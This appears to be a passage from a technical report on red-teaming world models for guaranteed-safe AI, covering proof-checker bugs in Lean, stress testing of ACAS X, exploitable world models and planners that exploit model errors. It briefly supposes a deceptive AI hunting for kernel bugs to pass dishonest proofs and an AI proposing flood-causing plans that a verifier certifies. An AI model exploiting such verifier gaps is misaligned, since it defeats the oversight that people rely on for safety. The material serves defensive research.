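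AI systems have been used both to verify software and to attack it. Lean's developers (2026) report that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The AI then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit. The theorem does not cover corrupt or hostile files that the library did not compress itself. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a programmer's attack on a verified zlib using a fuzzer and, heavily, the AI model Claude. The application code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the attack found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. According to the original post, one was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the support code that every Lean program relies on.

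Attacks have also targeted the proof checker. Lean's release notes of July 2026 describe a bug in its *kernel*, the small program that makes the final check of each proof. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept any theorem, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The developers point out that such a program already had cruder ways to cheat, and that the bug did not affect the separate tool they recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug that made a very short bogus proof of the theorem appear checked.

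These bugs matter for guaranteed-safe AI because an untrusted AI may write the certificate, and a deceptive one would have a reason to look for them. A practical defence is to check each proof with several independently written kernels, which would catch most faulty proofs. Lean already has at least four such kernels.

### How far the pattern carries over

Most of the errors in these cases involved something the formal model left out, such as duplicated packets, a 16-bit limit or the moment of installing a key. Attackers partly create this pattern, because they know where a proof stops and concentrate their efforts there. But Fonseca and colleagues also searched the proved protocols, and Yang and colleagues aimed their generator at the part of the compiler that CompCert's proof covers. Neither group found bugs there, though the equivalent parts of unverified software have plenty, so where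 attackers search probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The evidence comes from a small, selected set of cases. Researchers choose well-known systems, and an attack that finds something is easier to publish than one that doesn't. Also, if one team fails to break in within six weeks, that doesn't show that a team with six months would fail.

Software is also easier to test than physical systems. Yang and colleagues compiled and ran a million random programs in about a week and a half on 20 machines, and comparing the compilers' outputs usually showed which one was wrong. Nobody can run a power grid or a hospital a million times to see which prediction was right. These results therefore apply best to cybersecurity, where ARIA plans to use a red team, and less well to physical systems.

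The boundary between what a world model covers and what it omits is also much harder to find. In the distributed systems, that boundary was a few hundred lines of code that a tester could read in full. In the reservoir model, every equation omits something, such as the wear on the valve or the farmers upstream, and no file lists the omissions. CompCert's developer could also deal with part of the front end permanently by proving it correct, but a valve that passes every test this year may start to stick next year.

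Of these cases, the ground vehicle with the poor braking model is the closest to a world-model error. Finding such an error requires comparing the model with something else. Where real-world tests are too dangerous, as in aircraft collision avoidance, engineers use a more detailed simulator.

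## Searching for errors by comparing the model with a better simulator

A *reference* is whatever someone compares the world model with: the real system, recorded data or a more detailed simulator. A simulator can run thousands of dangerous scenarios without hurting anyone. Suppose the maker of the reservoir's valve supplies a simulator that includes friction and grit. In it, as in reality, the valve sticks shut the seventh time it moves within an hour. Suppose also that operators free a stuck valve after two hours, during which rain adds about 8 units.

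The search runs in a loop. The red-teamer chooses a scenario, runs it in both the world model and the simulator, computes a score from the two results, and uses the scores so far to choose the next scenario. The red-teamer stops after finding enough false-safe errors or when the computing budget runs out. How well the search works depends mostly on the score and the rule for choosing scenarios.

### A score that rewards false-safe errors

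An obvious score is the size of the disagreement between the two predicted water levels, but a large disagreement about a nearly empty reservoir is harmless. A better score starts from the *signed margin* of a history, which is the amount by which the history meets the specification, or a negative number if it breaks it. For the flood limit, the margin of a history $h$ is

$$\rho(h) = 100 - \text{the highest water level in } h.$$

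Write $\rho_m$ for the smallest margin among the histories that the world model allows, and $\rho_r$ for the margin in the reference. The score

$$J = \min(\rho_m,\, -\rho_r)$$

is positive only if the model predicts safety and the reference predicts a flood. In the scenarios below, each plan releases as much water as the rain adds, so the model predicts a constant level.

| Level before the rain | Valve movements in hour 15 | Peak in the model | Peak in the simulator | Disagreement | Score $J$ |
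|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 8 | −72 |
| 90 | 8 | 90 | 98 | 8 | −2 |
| 94 | 8 | 94 | 102 | 8 | 2 |
| 96 | 8 | 96 | 104 | 8 | 4 |
| 94 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 0 | −6 |

The disagreement is 8 units in each of the first four rows, so a search that used it as the score would rate the harmless scenario in the top row the same as the floods. $J$ rises with the water level up to 96, then falls because the model's own margin becomes the smaller of the two numbers.

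The last row shows a weakness. With the water at 94, the score is −6 for any number of movements from zero to six, so it can't guide the search towards a seventh. The search can only find the seventh movement by chance, which is easy with eleven possibilities but hard if a failure needs a particular combination of a dozen settings. If the simulator reports the force that the valve's motor needs, and this force grows with each movement, the tester can add it to the score, but would only think to do so if they already suspected the valve.

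Most specifications contain several requirements. If all of them must hold, the overall margin is the smallest of the separate margins. The tester first has to put these on a common scale, since 2 units of water and 2 degrees of temperature are not comparable. If the specification limits a probability, say to 1 per cent a day, a single run has no margin. The tester has to estimate the probability from many runs of the same scenario, so each score takes a lot of computation and is noisy.

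### Choosing the next scenario

If a run takes a second or less, *falsification* is the natural starting point. It treats the search as an ordinary optimisation problem, describing each scenario as a list of numbers that a program adjusts to improve a score. Simulated annealing, for instance, makes small random changes and keeps those that improve the score, but occasionally keeps one that worsens it, to avoid getting stuck on a scenario that is better only than similar ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that falsification can handle much larger systems than formal verification can, but generally can't prove that no failures exist.

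If a run takes all night, thousands of runs are impractical, but *Bayesian optimisation* can work with tens or hundreds if the scenarios differ in only a few variables. It fits a statistical model to the scores obtained so far, then uses the model to estimate the score of every untried scenario and how uncertain each estimate is. The next run tests a scenario whose estimated score is high or very uncertain. The method usually assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. This is true of the reservoir's starting level but not of the number of valve movements, because the score jumps from −6 to 2 between the sixth movement and the seventh.

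Other failures build up over many steps. For these, Lee and colleagues use *adaptive stress testing*, which puts a reinforcement-learning program, one that learns by trial and reward, in charge of the environment. At each step $t$ the program chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as an hour's rain or a pilot's turn, when the simulator is in state $s_t$. It looks for the *most likely* path into the set $E$ of failures:

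$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

The program receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward, so the sum of these rewards is largest for the most likely path. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus if a failure has occurred and otherwise a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing. If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then to cause a more likely one. A flood that needs two independent 1-in-10 events gives a higher total reward than one that needs a single 1-in-1,000 event, regardless of how severe either flood is.

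The method also works if the tester can't see inside the simulator. In that case the program chooses only the *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds produce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier point by replaying them, then try different seeds from there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends this for aircraft encounters because the simulator combines sensor, aircraft and pilot models and is too complicated to control piece by piece.

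*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to something close to a world model, the part of a flight computer that predicts the aircraft's path. The method found more failures than random simulation, and they were more severe and more likely to occur.

Lee and colleagues also have a *differential* version, which runs two simulators in parallel and rewards a failure in one but not the other. They use it to compare two collision-avoidance systems in the same simulated world. Someone red-teaming a world model would instead run one plan in two simulated worlds. They would also have to specify the rain directly instead of relying on a shared seed, because the same seed produces the same rain only if both simulators use their random numbers in the same way.

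A tester who wants a failure rate, rather than just an example of a failure, can use *importance sampling*. Suppose that on one rainy day in 1,000, rain falls at more than 4.6 units an hour, enough to cause a flood under the plan that holds the water at 94. Random simulation would need about 1,000 runs to produce one flood. The tester instead draws such rain in half of the runs and gives each resulting flood a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. A hundred runs then produce about 50 floods, and the weighted average is 50 × 0.002/100, the correct 1 in 1,000. This is the rate in the simulator under the assumed weather. If the tester neglects some other kind of flood when choosing what to sample, the estimate may well be too low, with no sign of the error in the results.

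### Plausible scenarios

An unrestricted search finds failures that nobody could prevent, such as Lee and colleagues' example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. Comparing two simulations removes many of these cases, because any reasonable world model of traffic also predicts the crash, which makes $J$ negative. It doesn't remove scenarios that can't occur, or that lie so far outside the simulator's tested range that its prediction is worthless. Lee and colleagues found one aircraft encounter that begins with two planes flying away from each other while turning towards each other, and they say it is unclear how the planes could have got into that position.

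Testers therefore limit the search, either by fixing a range for each variable or, as in adaptive stress testing, by rewarding likely events. These limits usually come from past data, so they can hide real errors. Suppose the reservoir operators' records show at most two valve movements an hour. A probability model fitted to those records would give eight movements a probability near zero, and the search would discard the scenario that causes a flood. How often the operators moved the valves is irrelevant, because the AI now chooses the movements. The likelihood limits should apply to the rain and other outside events, while the search should cover any plan the verifier might accept. Testers can go further and search over the AI's whole policy.

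Lee and colleagues' tests show that a scenario generator can prevent a kind of failure from being found. In encounters between two aircraft, they found near-collisions due to unusually fast turns. For three aircraft, they used a different generator, which places the planes on a circle and points them all at the centre. They found no near-collisions of that kind with three aircraft, which they attribute to the generator.

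### ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace TCAS. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, it advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed.

The designers computed this advice in advance from a world model of a simplified encounter between two aircraft. The model has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time left until they are too close horizontally, and the advice currently in force. The vertical speeds change partly at random, and horizontal movement is represented only by the time remaining. A program worked backwards from the possible collision to calculate the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each state, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The result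 is a table that the aircraft uses in flight, interpolating between entries. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts 29,212,664 interpolation regions in the table and estimates that checking them directly would involve at least half a trillion cases.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes for the FAA in a more detailed simulator. It ran the actual ACAS X program and modeled three-dimensional flight, including turns, with up to three aircraft. The simulated pilots' ordinary flying followed a statistical model based on radar data from across US airspace. They followed every piece of advice exactly, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search program controlled what they did the rest of the time, and it counted a near-collision if two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

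For encounters between two aircraft, the program took 100 starting positions and found a path to a near-collision from 18. In one, ACAS X advises a pilot to climb, but the two planes swap altitudes before the pilot reacts, so the climb begins from below the other plane. ACAS X later reverses its advice, but too late given the pilot's delay. For three aircraft, the program succeeded from 25 of 100 starting positions. Some of these near-collisions happened because the aircraft exchange messages in pairs to settle who climbs and who descends. In rare cases, all three receive contradictory messages and none gets out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

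These percentages measure how often a search program designed to cause accidents succeeded, so they should not be read as accident rates. In nearly six million simulated encounters reported to the standards body RTCA, the probability of a near-collision was about 20 per cent lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 starting positions for encounters that ACAS X handles worse than TCAS. They kept the ten best paths from each, and 28 of these 27,000 paths ended in a near-collision. The reverse search, for encounters that TCAS handles worse, found 39 such paths.

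In 2015 a team led by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin analysed ACAS X using proofs instead of simulations. *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* and a longer journal version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, describe the work. For each piece of advice the team worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice avoids a collision. As *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their theorem, aircraft never collide if they start in the safe region of the current advice and the system gives new advice only when they are also in the new advice's safe region.

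The pilot figures from Lee and colleagues' simulator illustrate such a region. Suppose two planes approach each other in level flight at the same altitude, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, which is 25 feet a second. The plane stays level for five seconds, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, reaching 25 feet a second after about three seconds and gaining 39 feet. It needs another two and a half seconds to gain the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet. The advice is therefore safe only if it comes at least ten and a half seconds before the planes would be too close horizontally.

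Jeannin's team compared the safe regions with the real system's advice and found cases in which the two conflict. But the proof has its own simplifications. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) says that the proof treats two aircraft in a single vertical plane and that it took hundreds of hours of human work. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in the 2021 paper that counts the table's regions, add that earlier analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft may manoeuvre. They replaced these restrictions with a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

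All these findings are about the advice, and they don't necessarily reveal an error in the encounter model. Even a table computed from a perfect model would allow some collisions in exchange for fewer unnecessary alerts.

| Finding | What it reveals about the advice | What it reveals about the encounter model |
|---|---|---|
| Planes swap altitudes before the pilot reacts | It can make matters worse | Nothing by itself; the model may have given this a small, correct probability |
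| Fast turns cut the time to collision | It can come too late | Probably a weak spot, since one number stands for all horizontal movement |
| Three planes receive contradictory messages | The rules for coordinating it are flawed | A limit of scope, since the model contains two planes |
| TCAS alerts earlier and avoids a collision | ACAS X accepts some risk to reduce alerts | Nothing |
| The advice conflicts with a proved safe region | It can be unsafe under the proof's assumptions | Nothing until someone checks what the model predicted there |

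To expose a false-safe error in the encounter model, a tester would have to compare its prediction with the simulator's for the same situation. If the model gave a near-collision a probability of one in a million and the simulator produced one in every thousand runs, the model would be wrong. Neither team made this comparison. An earlier study, *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), applied probabilistic verification to ACAS X on tasks agreed with its developers. Such methods calculate the probabilities that a model implies, so they could provide the model's prediction for the comparison.

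Even if the comparison finds no errors, the model may still contain some. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that stress testing and estimates of failure probability give no guarantee, because either may miss some scenarios.

### How often simulated verdicts match real ones

Finding an error this way only helps if the simulator is closer to reality than the world model is. Self-driving cars should offer good evidence on this, because engineers test them both in simulators and on real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., October 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between the two. It gives no overall rate at which simulated and real verdicts agree, and the studies could hardly support one. Some direct or matched comparison with reality appears in 132 of them, but only 34 report safety outcomes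 such as collisions, and only 8 report how often the car passes a test or a person has to take over. Far more measure how well simulated sensor data or trajectories match real ones.

Such measurements are a poor substitute for comparing verdicts. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better-looking images may not change how a car behaves, and that when a car brakes just in time, a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail.

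Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish *false confidence*, where a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, from *false alarms*, where it fails only in simulation. A single agreement rate would hide the difference. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios both in simulation and in reality. The car passes both times in 90, fails both times in 1, fails only in simulation in 5, and fails only in reality in 4. The verdicts agree 91 per cent of the time, but the simulator has missed four of the five real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask for collections of paired runs that report all four numbers and separate routine scenarios from borderline ones. Until such data exist, red-teamers have little basis for assuming that a driving simulator gives the right verdict, and they should be even more cautious with a learned simulator. They should treat a disagreement between a simulator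 and a world model as a reason to investigate rather than proof that the model is wrong.

### Errors that the model and the reference share

A search that compares the world model with the reference cannot find a mistake that both make. Suppose the reservoir's engineers had written the detailed simulator using the same operators' records. It might include waves, evaporation and the exact shape of the basin, but its valve would never stick. With the water at 94 and eight movements, both models would give a peak of 94 and the score would be −6, as in the harmless case. More runs or a cleverer search would not change that. Lambertenghi and colleagues note more generally that repeating simulations reduces random error but not systematic modelling errors.

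A world model and the simulator used to check it are likely to share mistakes, because people who model the same thing tend to use the same data and conventions. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that shared data can make an AI system and the model that evaluates it fail together, and that the evaluation is useful only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular traffic simulators either give other drivers simple rules or replay recorded journeys. Replayed drivers don't respond to a self-driving car at all. If the simulator uses rules instead, a world model with the same rules would predict the same responses, and both could be wrong.

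The pilots in Lee and colleagues' simulator always follow the advice eventually. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had advised a climb. A search in the simulator cannot find an accident with this cause, and comparing the simulator with a world model that has the same pilots would not reveal the omission.

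Adding a third simulator helps only if it doesn't share the mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention methods that combine several driving simulators, but note that agreement among them does not establish that they match real driving. It would probably be more useful to list what the world model and the reference have in common, such as data sources, authors and standard formulas, and to use the available real-world tests to check those. The valve maker's simulator exposes the sticking because somebody once moved such a valve too often on a test bench and recorded what happened. Nobody has run a comparable test on the farmers upstream, so any simulator of them would rely on a guess, possibly the same one the world model makes.

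## Plans that exploit errors in the model

The searches described so far start when someone decides to look for errors. A planner that compares plans by their predicted results runs a similar search every time it plans, although nobody intends it to. A plan's predicted results can be good because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. A planner that has only the predictions can't distinguish these cases, and the more plans it compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the model is wrong about.

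Suppose the reservoir AI produces candidate plans by randomly varying the operators' schedules, and that 1 candidate in 1,000 moves the valve more than six times in a rainy hour. The AI chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which depends on how closely the release follows customers' orders. Frequent adjustments follow the orders more closely, and in the model they have no drawbacks, so the flawed plans look cheapest. An AI that compares $n$ plans meets at least one flawed plan with probability

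$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

Although the model is right about 99.9 per cent of the candidate plans, the chance that it is wrong about the one the AI picks is about 10 per cent with 100 candidates, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 99.995 per cent with 10,000. The AI is only trying to deliver water on time, but an AI that wanted a flood could propose the same plan.

Small random errors have a similar effect. Suppose 10,000 plans have the same true cost, and the model's cost estimates have normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. The lowest estimate will typically be almost 4 units too low. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

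A verifier that uses the same model doesn't solve the problem, because the flawed plans pass its check. The check can even raise the proportion of flawed plans. About 10 of the 10,000 candidates are flawed, but if the forecast is so severe that only 20 plans pass, including those 10, half of the certified plans are false-safe. Optimisation also tends to use up safety margins. If the plant earned money for stored water, the best certified plan would hold the level at 100 instead of 94, and any rain above the predicted 4 units an hour would cause a flood.

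### When the model ranks two policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of failure. Write $M$ for the real world, $\widehat{M}$ for the model and $V_\pi(M)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in the real world. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$V_\pi(M) > V_{\pi'}(M) \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\pi'}(\widehat{M}) > V_\pi(\widehat{M}).$$

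In hour 15 of the reservoir example, $\pi$ could move the valve once and $\pi'$ eight times. The model ranks $\pi'$ higher because $\pi'$ follows the orders more closely, but $\pi$ is actually better because it doesn't cause a flood.

The paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable if policies may vary freely over time. The model and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper reaches a similar conclusion for large sets of policies that don't depend on the time. It also shows that choosing from a finite list, such as the reservoir's $11^{24}$ schedules, gives no general guarantee against exploitation.

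These theorems are less alarming than they sound, because the reversed pair may consist of two terrible policies that no planner would choose, or the difference between them may be tiny. They suggest that it is more useful to ask how large the reversals are and whether a planner would find them than to ask whether a model is exploitable, since almost every model is. The paper also relaxes its definition and derives a planning horizon within which the relaxed form of exploitation can't occur.

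### A game between the model and the policy

Dann and colleagues, who favour accurate policy values as the measure of fidelity, treat model-building as a game against a policy that looks for errors. Write $G(\pi, \widehat{M})$ for the size of policy $\pi$'s value gap, $|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M})|$. The game is then

$$\min_{\widehat{M} \in \mathcal{M}} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; G(\pi, \widehat{M}).$$

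$\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration, and the policy player chooses the policy with the largest gap. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models the designers could build, and the model player chooses the model whose largest gap is smallest.

A red-teamer plays only the policy's side, because the model is already fixed. The absolute value should also be dropped, since it treats a model that is too pessimistic as being as bad as one that is too optimistic. To find false-safe errors, the red-teamer looks for a policy $\pi$ that makes $V_\pi(\widehat{M}) - V_\pi(M)$ large and positive. If value is the probability of avoiding a flood, the eight-adjustment plan has a gap of 1 in the original reservoir model, the largest possible. A model whose valve jams on the seventh movement would reduce this gap to zero, but the model player can choose it only if $\mathcal{M}$ includes models with jamming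 valves.

$V_\pi(M)$ depends on the real world, so finding the worst policy directly would mean running every candidate policy there. To avoid this, Dann and colleagues break the gap down into single steps.

### From whole policies to single steps

Let $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the real probability distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\widehat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a)$ the distribution that the model gives. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$, running in reality, takes action $a$ in state $s$. Later visits count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ per step. Then

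$$V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M}) = \gamma \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, \epsilon_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\epsilon_\pi(s,a)$ is how much better or worse the real next state is than the predicted one, on average, when the model's own values are used to rate both. If the valve sticks and the water ends the hour at 98 instead of 94, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the model's value for 98 minus its value for 94. A policy therefore has a large value gap only if it often reaches situations where the model is wrong about the next step, or reaches a few where the error matters a great deal.

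The size of each one-step error is at most $L_v W_1(P,\widehat{P})$, where $L_v$ is the most the value can change when the state changes by one unit. $W_1$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. When both outcomes are certain, it is the distance between them, which is 4 units for levels of 94 and 98.

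A flood limit doesn't fit this bound well. A peak of 100 is safe and a peak of 100.1 is not, so the probability of avoiding a flood can jump from 1 to 0 over a tiny change in level, and no finite $L_v$ exists. To use this bound, the engineers would need a value that falls gradually as the water nears the limit. Dann and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need smooth values and uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By that measure, a certain prediction of 94 is completely wrong if the level is certain to be 94.1.

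Nobody has a formula for $P$, but a *critic*, a function that scores transitions, can estimate $W_1$ from examples. Training raises its scores for real transitions and lowers them for predicted ones. If the score can change by at most one point per unit of state, the largest possible difference between the two average scores equals $W_1$. In the reservoir, a critic whose score is the water level would give a difference of 98 − 94 = 4.

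The critic learns from data, which may come from very different situations from those the policy reaches. The *coverage constant* $\kappa$ measures this mismatch. It is the smallest number for which $d_\pi(s,a) \le \kappa\, d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$ for every policy in $\Pi$ and every state and action, where $d_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the data. The result is the bound

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M}) \right| \le \gamma L_v \, \kappa \; \mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{data}}}\!\left[ W_1(P,\widehat{P}) \right].$$

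Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the hours in the operators' records had eight valve movements, and the model is wrong by 4 units in those hours and right in all others. Its average error is only 0.004 units. But the AI's plan includes one such hour every day, so $\kappa$ is at least 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000, and multiplying the average error by 1,000 gives 4 units. The actual records contain no such hour, so no finite $\kappa$ exists and the bound does not limit the model's error on the AI's plan.

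### A policy rewarded for finding errors

To get a useful bound, someone has to collect data where an exploiting policy would go, which isn't known in advance. Dann and colleagues' solution is to train a policy to look for errors. They define a second decision problem, the *Error-MDP*, with the same states, actions and real dynamics as the original. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of such a problem.) The reward for each step is the model's one-step error, $W_1(P,\widehat{P})$. If $V^*_{\text{err}}$ is the highest total reward any policy can get in this problem, then

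$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M}) \right| \le \gamma L_v V^*_{\text{err}}.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the policy with the highest reward, so a question about whole policies becomes a standard training task. Dann and colleagues prove only the inequality, though they call this a duality and describe the two problems as equivalent. If even the best error-seeking policy finds little error, no policy has a large value gap, but if it finds a lot, the gap may still be small. In the reservoir, such a policy might repeatedly jam the valve with the water at 20, collecting a large reward without coming near a flood.

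Dann and colleagues meet a related problem in practice. An unrestricted error-seeker might study how a robot tumbles about after it has already fallen over, so they add the ordinary task reward to keep the policy competent. For a certified system, it would make more sense to restrict the search to plans that the verifier accepts. With that change, their training method becomes a red-teaming procedure:

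1. Run the current error-seeking policy in the reference and record each state, action and next state.
2. Have the world model predict the next state for the same states and actions.
3. Retrain the critic to tell the recorded next states from the predicted ones.
4. Retrain the policy to reach situations where the critic finds large errors, and return to step 1.
5. Along the way, submit the plans with large errors to the verifier. Any that it certifies but that break the specification in the reference contain false-safe errors.

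Dann and colleagues also retrain the model in every round, as its developer would want. An auditor should leave the model unchanged until the search ends, so that the findings apply to the model in use.

The procedure needs a reference in which the red-teamer can choose the actions. Dann and colleagues list this as a limitation. They suggest reweighting existing data when the red-teamer can't choose the actions, but they didn't test that. At the reservoir, the team could try eight valve movements with the water low, but couldn't responsibly try them with the water at 96 in heavy rain. It could use the valve maker's simulator instead, but the bound would then limit the model's disagreement with the simulator, not with reality.

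The critic can also be wrong. If it reports a large error where there is none, the policy goes there and collects real data, from which the critic learns. But if it misses an error, nothing directs the policy to that situation, and the error may never be found. Dann and colleagues analyse one version of the game that penalises sampling too far from a fixed starting distribution. This should give the policy some chance of visiting situations it would otherwise neglect, provided the starting distribution includes them.

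### Tests on simulated robots

Dann and colleagues first illustrate the method with an agent that crosses a two-dimensional space divided by a wall. The only way through is a narrow gap, where a strong wind pushes the agent downwards. Data from random movements rarely include the gap, so the first model gets the wind wrong. The critic locates the error, the next rounds of sampling concentrate on the gap, and the final model predicts the wind correctly.

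They then used five simulated control tasks, from a pendulum described by 3 numbers to a running robot described by 23. Each has sensitive regions where the dynamics change abruptly, for example when a foot hits the ground, and the researchers deliberately under-represented these regions in the initial training data. Over five runs per task, the method reduced prediction error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. Average error over all states also fell in four of the tasks, but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 in the pendulum task. Some of the improvement may come from extra data rather than from the critic's choice of where to collect it, because ordinary training used only the biased initial data while the new method could collect more.

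A second experiment is fairer, because each method collected a million steps of its own data, the ordinary method using a policy that pursued the task's reward. For each method, Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside the learned model and ran it in the original environment. Policies trained in models from Dann and colleagues' method came close to the best achievable result on all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary models failed on three. This is good evidence that looking for errors produces models that are harder to exploit, at least in small problems. The networks were small enough that they think one ordinary computer could repeat the work in about a week, and the "real" environment in every test was a simulator.

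### Longer searches that end in failure

If planners exploit model errors, a longer search should eventually produce worse plans. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this on the published versions of two *latent* world models, which predict a compressed numerical summary of the next camera image instead of the image itself. They used DINO-WM to plan for an agent that goes through a door in a wall (Wall, 148 problems). They used LeWM for a similar two-room task (TwoRoom, 200 problems) and for a robot arm that moves a cube (Cube, 200 problems).

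The planner used the *cross-entropy method*, which draws 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 iterations, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in a simulator after every iteration.

On Wall, 56 per cent of plans succeeded after 11 iterations, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Success fell much less on the other two tasks, from 68 to 64 per cent on Cube and from 80 to 77 per cent on TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues also measured the share of problems that the planner had solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. This share, which they call the *adversarial rate*, was 52 per cent on Wall, 16 per cent on Cube and 7 per cent on TwoRoom.

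They traced how selection goes wrong on Wall by executing 50 candidate plans from a single iteration. At iteration 10, about 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs, but at iteration 20 only 44 per cent did. By then the remaining candidates were so similar in quality that the planner was choosing between them mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

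The largest of these errors came from a mistake in the published training data for Wall, where the agent moves twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model learned this mismatch, and its error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. But it predicted that each action would change the agent's position by half the true amount, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent.

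Exploitation was common in only some of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, which included a third model, JEPA-WM. Seven had adversarial rates between 14 and 68 per cent. The other six had rates of 8 per cent or lower, including two at zero. A red-teamer therefore can't assume that a longer search makes plans worse, but can check by repeating this test. The researchers suggest starting with about 50 problems. The test needs only a reference in which to execute the intermediate plans. These rates are not rates of false-safe error, because a failure here means missing the goal and no verifier had certified any of the plans.

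### Why the failing plans look normal

None of the scores that Tian and colleagues tested reliably separated failing plans from successful ones. For each score, they measured the probability that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

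These scores fail because they are computed from the prediction, which the planner has optimized to look like success. For a failing plan, the model predicts an ordinary final state at the goal. Scores based on the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, reaching at most 0.63, because many of the failing plans there used unusually large actions. On Cube they reached only 0.56.

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the *round-trip check*, compares the actions with the prediction. A small network, trained on real transitions, looks at two consecutive predicted states and works out which actions would lead from one to the other. If its answer differs from the planned actions, the plan gets a penalty:

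$$\tilde{c}(a) = \hat{c}(a) + \lambda\, r(a),$$

where $\hat{c}(a)$ is the predicted cost of the plan $a$, $r(a)$ is the average squared mismatch and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. An earlier method, ACID, does this for individual actions. The models here predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state, so the individual actions can't be recovered. Their sum can, at least in tasks where actions simply add up, so the network estimates only the sum.

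The check raised success from 39 to 76 per cent on Wall and from 64 to 79 per cent on Cube, and added at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time. The Wall result was close to the corrected model's 82 per cent, although the check used no information about the faulty labels. The largest gain, from 56 to 94 per cent, was with JEPA-WM and a different planner. The check did not significantly improve planners with low adversarial rates, and several did worse with it, including one whose success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. Tian and colleagues recommend using it only where their test shows a problem.

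A planner may also find plans that get around the check, since the penalty is part of the score it optimises. When the researchers doubled the search on the Wall task to 60 iterations, the success rate with the check fell from 76 to 65 per cent. It didn't fall like this on the other two tasks, so the result is only weak evidence that planners get around the check.

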